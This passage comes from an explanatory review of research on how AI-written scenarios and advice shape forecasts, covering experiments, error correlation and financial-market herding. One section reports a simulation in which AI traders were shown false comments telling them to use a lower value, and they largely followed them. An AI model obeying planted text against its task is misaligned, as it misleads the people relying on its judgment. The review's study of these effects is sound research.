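| Look ahead with 5–15 messages | 7.20 |
| Look ahead with 16 or more messages | 5.35 |

Thinking about the future beforehand improved the proposals, moderate help from ChatGPT improved them further, and heavy use erased nearly all of the gain. The gap between moderate and heavy users is about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for groups of 63. Some of the paper's other statistics are inconsistent. For example, one row pairs a test statistic of 8.22 with a p-value of 0.451, which can't both be right with groups of this size.

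Cristofaro and colleagues think heavy users handed their thinking over to ChatGPT while moderate users stayed engaged. They measured engagement by time on the task, which averaged 61 minutes for moderate users, 45 for heavy users and 34 for people without ChatGPT. These totals include time spent waiting for and reading replies, so they are a rough guide to effort. People without ChatGPT spent the least time but still outscored heavy users by almost a point. The researchers fixed the number of messages in advance, so heavy users may have padded their conversations to reach 16. The experiment also doesn't show what effect today's much stronger assistants would have. It is still one of the few studies in which people used AI to imagine a future and then produced a plan that others could judge.

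### What carries a story into a plan

Of the differences between these cases, whose task the story describes has the best evidence, because the tax experiments gave both groups the same texts. People discounted gloomy stories about work they believed they controlled but followed them when the work was someone else's. Strong prior opinions also seem to protect people from being swayed. At the ocean port that Phadnis and colleagues studied, experts changed 71% of their judgments after working through one scenario, but only 37% of those they had been certain about. Part of that gap arises because someone who is already certain can't become more certain.

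How soon a decision must be made seems to matter less than one might expect. The students ignored worst cases even for assignments due within three weeks, and Menon and Zhang's respondents reacted no more to a 2026 date than to a 2060 one. But neither study asked people to commit money or stock on a set date, and an urgent decision leaves less time for a story's first impression to fade.

The form of the decision probably matters more. The size of a production order is based on a forecast, so a story that distorts the forecast also distorts the order. A parent's estimate of how likely a good climate future is has a less direct connection to their support for a tax. In Powdthavee and colleagues' data, each additional point of perceived likelihood was associated with about a quarter of a point more policy support. Even if that link were causal, the largest drop in perceived likelihood, 0.42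 points, would have lowered support by only 0.1 points, too little for their experiment to detect.

A story should have the most influence on a decision like the weekly order for Product K, because the manager doesn't control demand and must soon choose a specific number. It should have less influence on the search for a new supplier, which is the manager's own project and probably already has a promised date. After reading one gloomy story about the supplier, the manager might cut next week's order, although the story justifies very little change there, and ignore a warning about delays to the new supplier that would probably be right.

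## Ways of presenting scenarios that lead to better forecasts

A manager who wants to read the assistant's stories about Product K without letting them sway the forecast could try putting numbers on the stories, asking for more of them, forecasting before reading them, or having the assistant flag its doubts. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but only on texts that people wrote or on AI answers to quiz and exam questions. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on forecasts that readers make from AI-written scenarios and a data series.

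### A number and a probability for each story

The first remedy is to write down the demand for Product K under each story and that story's probability, then combine the figures as in the calculation that gave 124 units.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, as well as AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public, for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast the US economy overall and under each scenario.

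The economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance on average, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their median forecast of annual growth in 2045–2049 was 3.5% if progress was rapid and 2.5% overall. If g is growth in the other two scenarios together, then

0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × g = 2.5,

so g is about 2.3%. (This is rough, because it mixes average probabilities with median forecasts.) Growth in the rapid scenario is more than a percentage point higher, but the scenario raises the overall forecast by less than 0.2 points because the economists thought it unlikely.

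Karger and colleagues also checked that each person's three probabilities added up to 100% and that their forecasts under each scenario were compatible with their overall forecast. They contacted people whose answers failed and let them revise, which barely changed the group results. The same check would catch a manager who gives the gloomy story a 10% chance but cuts the forecast to 110.

With separate numbers, people can also see what they disagree about. Two managers with different forecasts for Product K may disagree about whether the supplier will stop delivering or about how much a stoppage would hurt sales. The experts in the survey disagreed mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less about how fast AI would progress.

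The survey shows that people can forecast this way, but not that it makes them more accurate, because the forecasts are for 2030 and 2050. Participants spent an average of about eight hours on their forecasts. They also saw all three scenarios together, which could cause the contrast effect that Goodwin and colleagues found, so a manager would do better to write down a figure for the first scenario before reading the second.

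### The choice of scenarios

The slow scenario in that survey closely resembles one from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 post on the EA Forum, objected that even the slowest of LEAP's three scenarios assumed a great deal of progress. In that scenario, by 2030 AI would handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots would load dishwashers in some homes. Respondents could not choose "none of these". The critic feared that the options on offer would pull people's answers towards them, an effect called anchoring, and wanted the slowest scenario to describe little or no progress.

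One of the survey's authors replied that respondents had to choose the scenario that would best match reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author thought the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this, and said that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer. Some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author agreed that framing always matters and said the institute was testing for its effects.

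Neither side could show whether anchoring had occurred, because testing for it requires giving different people different sets of scenarios. The critic cited an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another. The author replied that very small probabilities are a special case. AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so at least that part of the slow scenario looks less ambitious than it did in 2025.

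The critic was also clearly right that the report wrongly presented the survey's answers as probabilities. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, but so might someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will. The institute changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, according to a comment there.

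The problem is worse when an assistant supplies only a best and a worst case, because a manager may divide 100% between two outcomes that together have perhaps a 20% chance of happening. The list needs a third scenario for an ordinary week.

### Explaining more than one outcome

Explaining how something could happen makes it seem more likely, so explaining a second outcome might undo the effect. Hirt and Markman tested this with 307 students in *Multiple Explanation* (1995). Each student read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. The descriptions included two risky and two cautious answers from each firefighter on a test of risk-taking, so they showed no link between risk-taking and success.

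Some students then explained why a positive link, a negative link or no link might exist. Others explained two of these in turn, and a control group did maths problems. All then rated the true relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no link.

| What students explained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 8.24 |
| Positive link only | 10.12 |
| No link only | 8.10 |
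| Negative link only | 5.87 |
| Positive and negative | 8.69 to 8.93 |
| Positive and no link | 8.38 to 8.57 |
| Negative and no link | 8.24 to 8.46 |

The ranges give the results for the two orders in which students could write the explanations. In either order, the second explanation removed the whole effect of the first, even when the two outcomes were not opposites. If students had averaged their two explanations, those who explained a negative link and no link would have ended up near 7. Hirt and Markman conclude that explaining a second outcome prompts people to consider others. In a later study, they found that the effect of explaining an alternative depends on how plausible it seems.

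Students were about equally confident in every group. The second explanation undid the harm from explaining one outcome, but it only returned students to the view of the control group, who explained nothing. That view was still above 7, although the cases showed no link.

This result seems to conflict with the Bilkent experiment, where students who read two opposing stories made worse forecasts. But the Bilkent students read their stories instead of writing them, and each chart ended with a movement that favoured one story. For Product K, a useful extra story might be that last week's 99 units were due to chance and demand returns to normal, though no experiment has tested such a story.

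In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people gave probabilities for two-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's guess. Those who also saw AI-written arguments for both answers were more accurate than the others when the AI's guess was wrong, but not overall, which suggests that the arguments made them less accurate when the AI was right.

### Training in scenarios or in probabilities

The best comparison of scenarios with another method comes from the geopolitical forecasting tournament whose written rationales Karvetski and colleagues analysed. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

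Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, use decision trees, and avoid predicting too much change or giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to look up how often similar events happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams.

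The researchers scored accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). The figures below are simple averages of the first year's scores for the first week, the middle two weeks and the last week of each question.

| How people worked | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Seeing others' forecasts | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
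| In teams | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Across the three rows, scenario training cut the score by about 5% and probability training by about 13%. Both the gain from scenario training and the extra gain from probability training are probably not due to chance. In the second year, the researchers kept probability training and dropped scenario training.

The tournament predates AI assistants, and the scenario course taught people to build scenarios and avoid their pitfalls. Most people who ask an AI for a story will do less than that. Even so, a manager with 45 minutes to spare would probably gain more from counting past supplier disputes and how many ended in a stoppage than from reading a scenario.

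Giving the same lessons to the AI has not worked as well. Schoenegger and colleagues instructed one of their assistants to start from how often similar events happen, but its users were no more accurate than those who had the overconfident assistant. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many prompts on AI models that were making their own forecasts. One prompt told the model to analyse hypothetical scenarios and then imagine that its forecast had failed, and another told it to start from past frequencies. Neither reliably changed accuracy after a correction for the number of comparisons.

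### Making probabilities add up, then averaging them

Stories can raise readers' probability estimates for every outcome until the total passes 100%. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested a simple correction. They gave 50 UK intelligence analysts an invented case in which a detainee belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts estimated the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe, using the tribes' shares of the population and 12 clues, such as whether the detainee had a job.

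Half of the analysts used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method from intelligence training in which the analyst scores every clue against every hypothesis. Their four probabilities added up to an average of 177%, compared with 154% for analysts who worked as they liked. When the same analysts judged only whether the person was friendly or hostile, the totals were close to 100%. The structured method did not improve accuracy.

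The correction replaces an analyst's probabilities with the nearest set that adds up to 100%. If an analyst answers 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so each figure drops by 5 points. The correction cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it further, to 9 points. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three analysts.

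Some of this gain would have come from any set of numbers, since Mandel and colleagues found that averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers about as much. By their formula, the correct probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. An analyst who answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 percentage points on average, less than the typical analyst was after the correction. An analyst who ignored all 12 clues and repeated the tribes' population shares would have been off by 9.5 points, almost as accurate as the average of all 50 analysts' answers.

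Averaging still helped the analysts rank the tribes by likelihood, but it did not help with random answers. For Product K, the manager could ask two colleagues for probabilities, scale each person's figures to total 100% and average the results. The colleagues have to answer independently. Asking an assistant for several estimates in a single reply helped little in Jhang's tests. Mandel and colleagues did not use AI-written text, but the correction is arithmetic and works the same way wherever the stories come from.

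### Helping to write the scenarios

Another remedy, which follows from Goodwin and Wright's objection, is for forecasters to help write the stories. *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a workshop that gave people a larger role. Ten managers planning recycling systems for the Swedish city of Borås worked in two groups, each choosing one direction for each of seven themes, such as energy prices or how households sort waste. Facilitators turned these choices into prompts for ChatGPT, which wrote a scenario for each group. When the managers discussed the results, they noticed that ChatGPT had treated one trend as good news when some of them thought it was bad.

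Six of the ten answered a survey afterwards. They tended to agree that creating a scenario gave them a sense of ownership and that ChatGPT had added value. Half thought the scenario they had helped create captured the future best. Persson and colleagues take this as a sign that writing a scenario doesn't bias people towards it, but there were four scenarios, so only a quarter would be expected to choose their own at random. Six responses are too few to show whether there was a bias.

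The workshop used AI-written scenarios, but nobody made forecasts that researchers could score. Ownership may help a plan survive in an organisation without making it more accurate. Students who wrote worst-case scenarios about their own assignments still ignored those scenarios.

### Forecasting before reading

If the first thing people read shapes their judgment most, the manager should look at the data and write down a forecast before reading the scenarios. *First Impressions* (2026) reports the closest test, in which 278 people read customer reviews and an AI summary in different orders. Whichever came first had the most influence, and a summary read after the reviews often had no effect. Negative summaries influenced people more than positive ones, so it may be more important to delay reading the pessimistic scenario.

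A first forecast protects people less against an AI's influence when they don't trust their own number. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked people to commit to an estimate of the number of beans in a jar before showing them one from GPT-4o. About half of the AI's estimates were deliberately poor. People still moved more than halfway to the AI's estimate in 61% of cases, and adopted it almost exactly in 33%. A manager with 20 weeks of sales data has better grounds for a first forecast than someone looking at a jar.

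The manager's first forecast should start from the forecasting software's figure or the 20-week average, because even the Bilkent students who saw only charts followed the latest week and did worse than the software. *Supporting Judgment in Predictive Analytics*, a review with an experiment, warns that scenarios can lead people to underestimate uncertainty, so the manager would still need to set the range from past data.

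### Disclaimers and highlighted doubts

Bo and colleagues also tested changes to the AI's text. They had 400 people answer two hard LSAT questions and estimate the contents of two jars. After giving their first answers, people saw one of four versions of GPT-4o's advice. One version was the plain advice with an explanation, and another added a reminder to verify the information. A third highlighted words where the model's uncertainty was high, and the last gave reasons for an answer without stating it.

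The table shows how often people followed the advice when it was better than their own answer and when it wasn't. For the jars, following means moving more than halfway toward the advice.

| Version | LSAT, good advice (%) | LSAT, bad advice (%) | Jars, good advice (%) | Jars, bad advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 | 56 | 80 | 61 |
| Disclaimer | 71 | 44 | 74 | 53 |
| Highlighting | 52 | 38 | 80 | 58 |
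| Unstated answer | 58 | 37 | 45 | 45 |

On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer widened the gap between good and bad advice from 10 points to 27, and it was the only version that reliably helped people tell the two apart. No version helped on the jar task, which is closer to a sales forecast. In each task, the final answers were about equally accurate across all four versions. On the LSAT, people's confidence also rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had decided correctly.

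A disclaimer is easy to add, but Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore one they see every day. The weakness of highlighting is that it marks words the model generated with low confidence, not claims that are unlikely to be true. In a story about Product K, it might mark an unusual adjective and leave "the supplier stops deliveries" unmarked.

Pointing out contradictions in a scenario may help more. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong AI answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and it suggests detecting and highlighting these automatically. For example, a tool could flag a gloomy story that calls demand stable and then predicts that it will fall. But this method would miss stories that are consistent but wrong.

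Other changes in presentation have mostly altered how much people follow an AI without improving their judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how detailed the advice was and whether it came with a written explanation. These changes affected how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Overall, people rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%.

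Giving readers a reason to care about accuracy has worked better. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Access to the advice almost eliminated people's willingness to say they didn't know. Paying people for accuracy restored only a little of that willingness, but they sought and followed the advice less often and answered more accurately. A manager could create a similar incentive by recording a forecast before and after reading the stories each week and comparing both with actual sales.

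## What happens when many people read similar AI-written scenarios

A gloomy story that leads one manager to order ten phones too few harms only that manager's company. If a thousand managers read similar stories, their errors may all point the same way, which would mislead anyone who relies on their combined judgment, such as a wholesaler or an investor.

Suppose 1,000 shops each forecast demand of about 125 units, and each shop's error has a standard deviation, s, of 20 units. Let n be the number of forecasters and r the average correlation between two forecasters' errors. The variance of all the errors added together is ns² plus n(n − 1)rs², and dividing by n² gives

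variance of the mean = s²(1/n + r(1 − 1/n)).

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the average error has a standard deviation of about 0.6 units, so the shops' total order of 125,000 units is typically off by about 630. If r is 0.3, the standard deviation rises to about 11 units and the total is typically off by about 11,000, although no single shop's forecast is worse. Adding shops would hardly help, because only the 1/n part shrinks as n grows. With r at 0.3, the average of a thousand forecasts is about as accurate as the average of 3.3 independent ones.

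Experiments on advice suggest that a correlation of this size is plausible, because people move roughly 40% of the way towards an AI's figure. Suppose every manager starts with an independent error of typically 20 units, sees the same figure from an equally accurate assistant, and moves 40% of the way to it. The shared part of each final error has a variance of (0.4 × 20)² = 64 and the private part (0.6 × 20)² = 144, so the correlation between two managers' errors is 64/208, or 0.31. Each manager's typical error falls from 20 units to 14.4, but the typical error of the average of all 1,000 forecasts rises from 0.6 units to 8.

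This is a calculation based on experiments with individuals. Nobody appears to have measured r for people who read AI-written scenarios, and it would depend partly on whether they were forecasting the same thing. The Bilkent students who read stories gave more weight to the latest week of each chart. Among managers of different products, some would have had a good latest week and others a bad one, so most of that extra error would cancel in their average. People forecasting one series, such as the oil price, all see the same last point, so the extra error would stay in their average.

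### How alike AI answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4, about 22% of which involved hypothetical scenarios. They then had 25 models each answer 100 requests 50 times, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

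Those scores are less striking when compared with a fair baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the original study compared them only with scores for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which are close to 0.1. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8. A story in which Product K's sales fall because of its supplier and one in which they fall because of a rival's price cut might score 0.7 just because both are pessimistic paragraphs about phone sales.

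Some of the similarity remains after this correction, since the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models write metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear how much more alike the AI answers are than people's would be.

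Similar wording in scenarios does little harm to forecasts unless the scenarios also shift them in the same direction, so it is more useful to compare models' errors than their wording. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

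Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) did the same for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, averaging the three would cut the typical error by only 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent.

That correlation overstates how much faulty judgment the models share. Spiro defined the error as the probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who both correctly gave an event a 30% chance would therefore make identical "errors" whether or not it happened. Better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This fits the finding that many models overrate whichever outcome a question names.

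Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd moved in the models' direction, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. The remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary managers.

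### Better work, less variety

Research on writing and brainstorming has found a pattern like the one in the arithmetic, in which AI helps each person but makes the group's work less varied. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had used AI-generated ideas, but those stories were also more alike. The review also cites three studies in which each additional human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as each additional GPT-4 essay. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets and found that AI-generated ideas were less diverse than human ones in all five.

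The loss of diversity seems to be smaller outside the laboratory. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports that the diversity of ideas in published essays and artworks fell by a small but statistically significant amount after AI writing tools became common. The loss also depends on how people use the tools. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), AI help improved the quality of students' essays and made their structures more alike, but a different prompt to the same model made the structures more varied.

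None of this work scored forecasts. If its findings carry over to planning, ten companies in an industry might each get a well-written scenario about a supplier stoppage and none about a rival's new phone. That would matter only if the missing scenario came true, but nobody can know this beforehand, which is why planners want several scenarios. Some organisations already use AI to develop scenarios, but nobody seems to have checked whether those scenarios have grown more alike.

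### Where models disagree

Models from different companies can also give very different forecasts. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, asked ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to forecast share prices and earnings for 4,978 Chinese companies six months ahead. ChatGPT's price forecasts averaged 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, or about 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts averaged 0.40 yuan a share higher, or 68% of average actual earnings. ChatGPT's errors were also larger, by 12% for prices and 68% for earnings.

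The likely cause is news missing from ChatGPT's training data. The gap was widest for companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in Chinese media, and it reversed where the missing news was good. Adding summaries of two years of Chinese news to the prompts eliminated it. The two models hardly differed on American companies. The experiment with added news is strong evidence about the cause, but all the forecasts were for 31 December 2024, so the accuracy gap might be larger or smaller in another year.

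Users can reduce shared errors that come from missing information, unlike those that come from a model's habits, such as following trends. Managers who each give an assistant their own supplier records and sales figures should get stories that reflect real differences between their businesses. If they all type the same one-line request, the stories and any errors in them will reflect whatever the model happened to learn.

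Models also give different forecasts from the same news. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, had six models score how headlines from 2023 and 2024 would affect share prices. The typical spread between models was 12% to 39% of the average score, depending on the measure. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi venture, four models predicted that the news would help the shares the next day, while OpenAI's and Google's predicted that it would hurt them.

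This disagreement protects a market only if people use different models. Cheng and colleagues cite a May 2025 estimate that 59.7% of American chatbot users used ChatGPT and another 14.4% used Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on an OpenAI model. On those figures, two users picked at random would both be using OpenAI's models more than half the time.

Models can also look unanimous or divided depending on which answers a researcher counts. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) logged daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "Buy" about 97% of the time in calm markets and nearly 96% of the time after the market had fallen. But across all calls, 27.5% of DeepSeek's were "Sell", compared with 1.8% of Claude's.

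Both figures can be right because Zhang did not count a "hold" as a call. Most of DeepSeek's "Sells" must have come on days when at least one of the other models made no call on that stock. The 97% therefore overstates how alike the models were, although most calls were still "Buy". Zhang's data come from one person's trading system and mostly cover technology shares, so they are weak evidence about models' views in general.

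### Warnings and evidence from financial markets

Officials have worried most about shared errors in finance, because prices depend on everyone's trades together. In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system for the G20 countries, listed "market correlations" among the weaknesses that AI could worsen, according to Finadium's *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates*. In October 2025 it published a report on how authorities can monitor AI adoption, which Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) summarises. Sharecafe's *Global Regulators Increase Scrutiny of AI Risks* reports the FSB's warning that institutions relying too heavily on the same models and hardware could start to behave like a herd.

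By August 2026 the emphasis had moved to cyber risk. FSB chair Andrew Bailey stressed the effect of advanced AI on this risk in a letter to G20 finance ministers, according to the FSB (2026). He also warned that "AI-related optimism", meaning investors' hopes about AI, could deepen a future fall in the markets when combined with heavy borrowing, high share prices and market concentration. The warnings describe what could happen and include no estimate of how far shared models have already synchronised trading.

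*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of many people reading similar AI-written scenarios. It compares trading during 21 ChatGPT outages, all in US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, with trading at the same times of day over the previous five trading days. Trading by private investors fell by 5.6% during the outages. Shares also moved together less. The strongest common factor explained 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market, compared with 17.0% when ChatGPT was working.

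An outage is a good natural experiment because investors can't plan for it. But the study by He had no data on who was using ChatGPT or what they asked, and 21 short outages are a small sample when market-wide news can also make shares move together. The results are also compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, since one popular chatbot could make its own users more alike while its answers differ from those of its rivals.

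### Stories that many AI traders read

Researchers can give every trader in a simulated market the same story, though the traders are AI models. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave AI traders a signal of an asset's true value. The price followed that value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then showed every trader eight comments a round, all claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI models, the price's average distance from the true value rose to five to seven times its level with only random traders. Comments that pointed in mixed directions did not have this effect.

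The false comments also told the traders to use the lower value, so the result partly measures obedience. It still shows that adding readers helps little when they all read the same false story. In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues estimated that combining models, however many, could remove only about half of the variance in their trades that the true value didn't explain.

Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, tested whether balanced texts are safer, using announcements about six invented corporate events. Each market had 15 AI traders, five from each of three families of small open models. In some markets the traders saw only the facts, and in others they also saw one favourable and one unfavourable evaluation. This resembles adding an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario to data, except that the readers were AI models.

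The two evaluations did not cancel out. On average, all three families traded less, and buy orders fell by more than half. The traders' net purchases fell from about six shares per market to roughly zero. This drop appeared for all six events and recurred when the researchers reworded the texts. Li and Bandyopadhyay had no control text of equal length, so the longer announcement may account for some of the caution. The models they tested are also far weaker than current ones. Still, the experiment suggests that pairing a hopeful paragraph with a gloomy one can change a group's average.

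### Forecasts that change the outcome

When many people act on a forecast, they can bring about what it describes or prevent it. If a thousand shops read that a phone part may run short and all order early, the rush can empty the supplier's stock and cause the shortage. If phone makers read the same story and sign up second suppliers, a stoppage at the first one may do no harm, and the story will look like a false alarm.

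A simple model shows what this does to forecasts. Let f be the average forecast of demand and b the strength of the feedback, and suppose that demand would be 125 if forecasts had no effect:

actual demand = 125 + b(f − 125).

Suppose demand would be 125 units if the average forecast were 125, but gloomy stories lower that forecast to 105. Let b be the change in demand for each one-unit change in the average forecast. If b is 0.5, because shops that expect weak sales stock and advertise less, actual demand is 115. The forecast misses by 10 units instead of 20, so it looks better than it was. If b is −0.5, because manufacturers react to the gloom with price cuts that win back more buyers than were lost, demand is 135 and the forecast misses by 30. If b were 1, demand would match whatever the average forecast was. In such a market, past accuracy, usually the best guide to how good a forecaster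 is, can mislead.

Feedback can amplify or reverse forecast errors only when they tend in the same direction. One manager's forecast barely affects total demand, and a thousand independent errors mostly cancel out, leaving f very close to 125.

Most of the evidence that AI could set off such loops comes from simulations. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated market with up to 1,000 AI investors in which optimistic beliefs spread and produced self-fulfilling bubbles. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models AI wealth advisers that all use the same market data and risk models. Their clients' orders move prices, and the new prices feed into each adviser's next risk check, which can trigger more orders. The size of these effects depends on how strongly the designers make prices respond to orders. None of the studies in the survey had applied a standard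 measure of herding to AI systems trading in real markets.

In He's data, when ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by private investors tended to precede falling prices over the next few minutes and rising prices three to five days later. He interprets this as a shared overreaction that the market then corrected.

Markets can counteract similar choices in other ways too. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI models chose carriers in a freight market. Their choices were extremely concentrated on the first day. Prices, capacity and ratings then responded, and how long the concentration lasted depended more on the market's rules than on which models were choosing. Similarly, if every shop orders the same phone, the price rises or the stock runs out, and some shops have to reconsider their plans.

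### When a shared adviser helps

People's errors are rarely independent even before they read AI-written scenarios, because managers read the same trade press and remember the same last crisis. The arithmetic so far does not account for this. Specialists' models can share errors too. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combined forecast from 28 models had a relative error of about 0.66, compared with about 0.03 if the models had been independent and unbiased.

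The table shows the typical error, in units, of the 1,000 managers' average forecast if the assistant's errors are unrelated to theirs. As before, each manager has an error of 20 units and gives the assistant's figure a weight of 0.4.

| Managers' own errors | No assistant | Assistant's error is 20 | Assistant's error is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (r = 0) | 0.6 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Correlated (r = 0.3) | 11.0 | 10.4 | 7.7 |

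If the managers' errors are independent, even a very good assistant makes the average worse. If the errors are already correlated, an assistant no better than the managers helps slightly, and a better one helps a good deal. The second row is more realistic, but it is a little generous to the assistant, whose errors may resemble the managers' own. Spiro found that the models' errors across five subject areas followed much the same pattern as those of human forecasters before ChatGPT, although five areas are too few to be sure.

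Some evidence supports the hopeful case. Schoenegger and colleagues found that people forecast more accurately with a strong assistant, even an overconfident one, than with a weaker model. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with AI models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their own private information and followed the crowd less than people had, so Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles. But each participant in such an experiment has different private information, whereas people who ask one assistant the same question may get the same story.

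*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In its theoretical model, prices become more accurate as the first investors adopt AI, because they trade on better information. As adoption spreads, the investors' shared errors matter more and prices become less accurate again. The paper also finds that prices absorbed information more slowly during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that AI was helping on balance at the time. Another paper used the same kind of event and concluded that ChatGPT made private investors overreact together. The two papers measure different things, and neither shows how close the market is to the point where more adoption makes prices less accurate.

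A group can keep much of the benefit of AI if its sources differ. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that the best mix of five forecasts per question always came from more than one model. Grok 4 ranked third for accuracy but was the hardest to replace, because its errors were the least like the others'. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a study in which AI forecasters herded when they all received the same evidence but not when each received different evidence.

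Giving each person more sources does not guarantee better forecasts, however. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) studied financial analysts after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Analysts who adopted it drew on 40% more distinct sources in their reports, but their forecast errors rose by 59%. The researchers attribute the larger errors to a more balanced mix of good and bad news, which analysts found harder to combine into one number.
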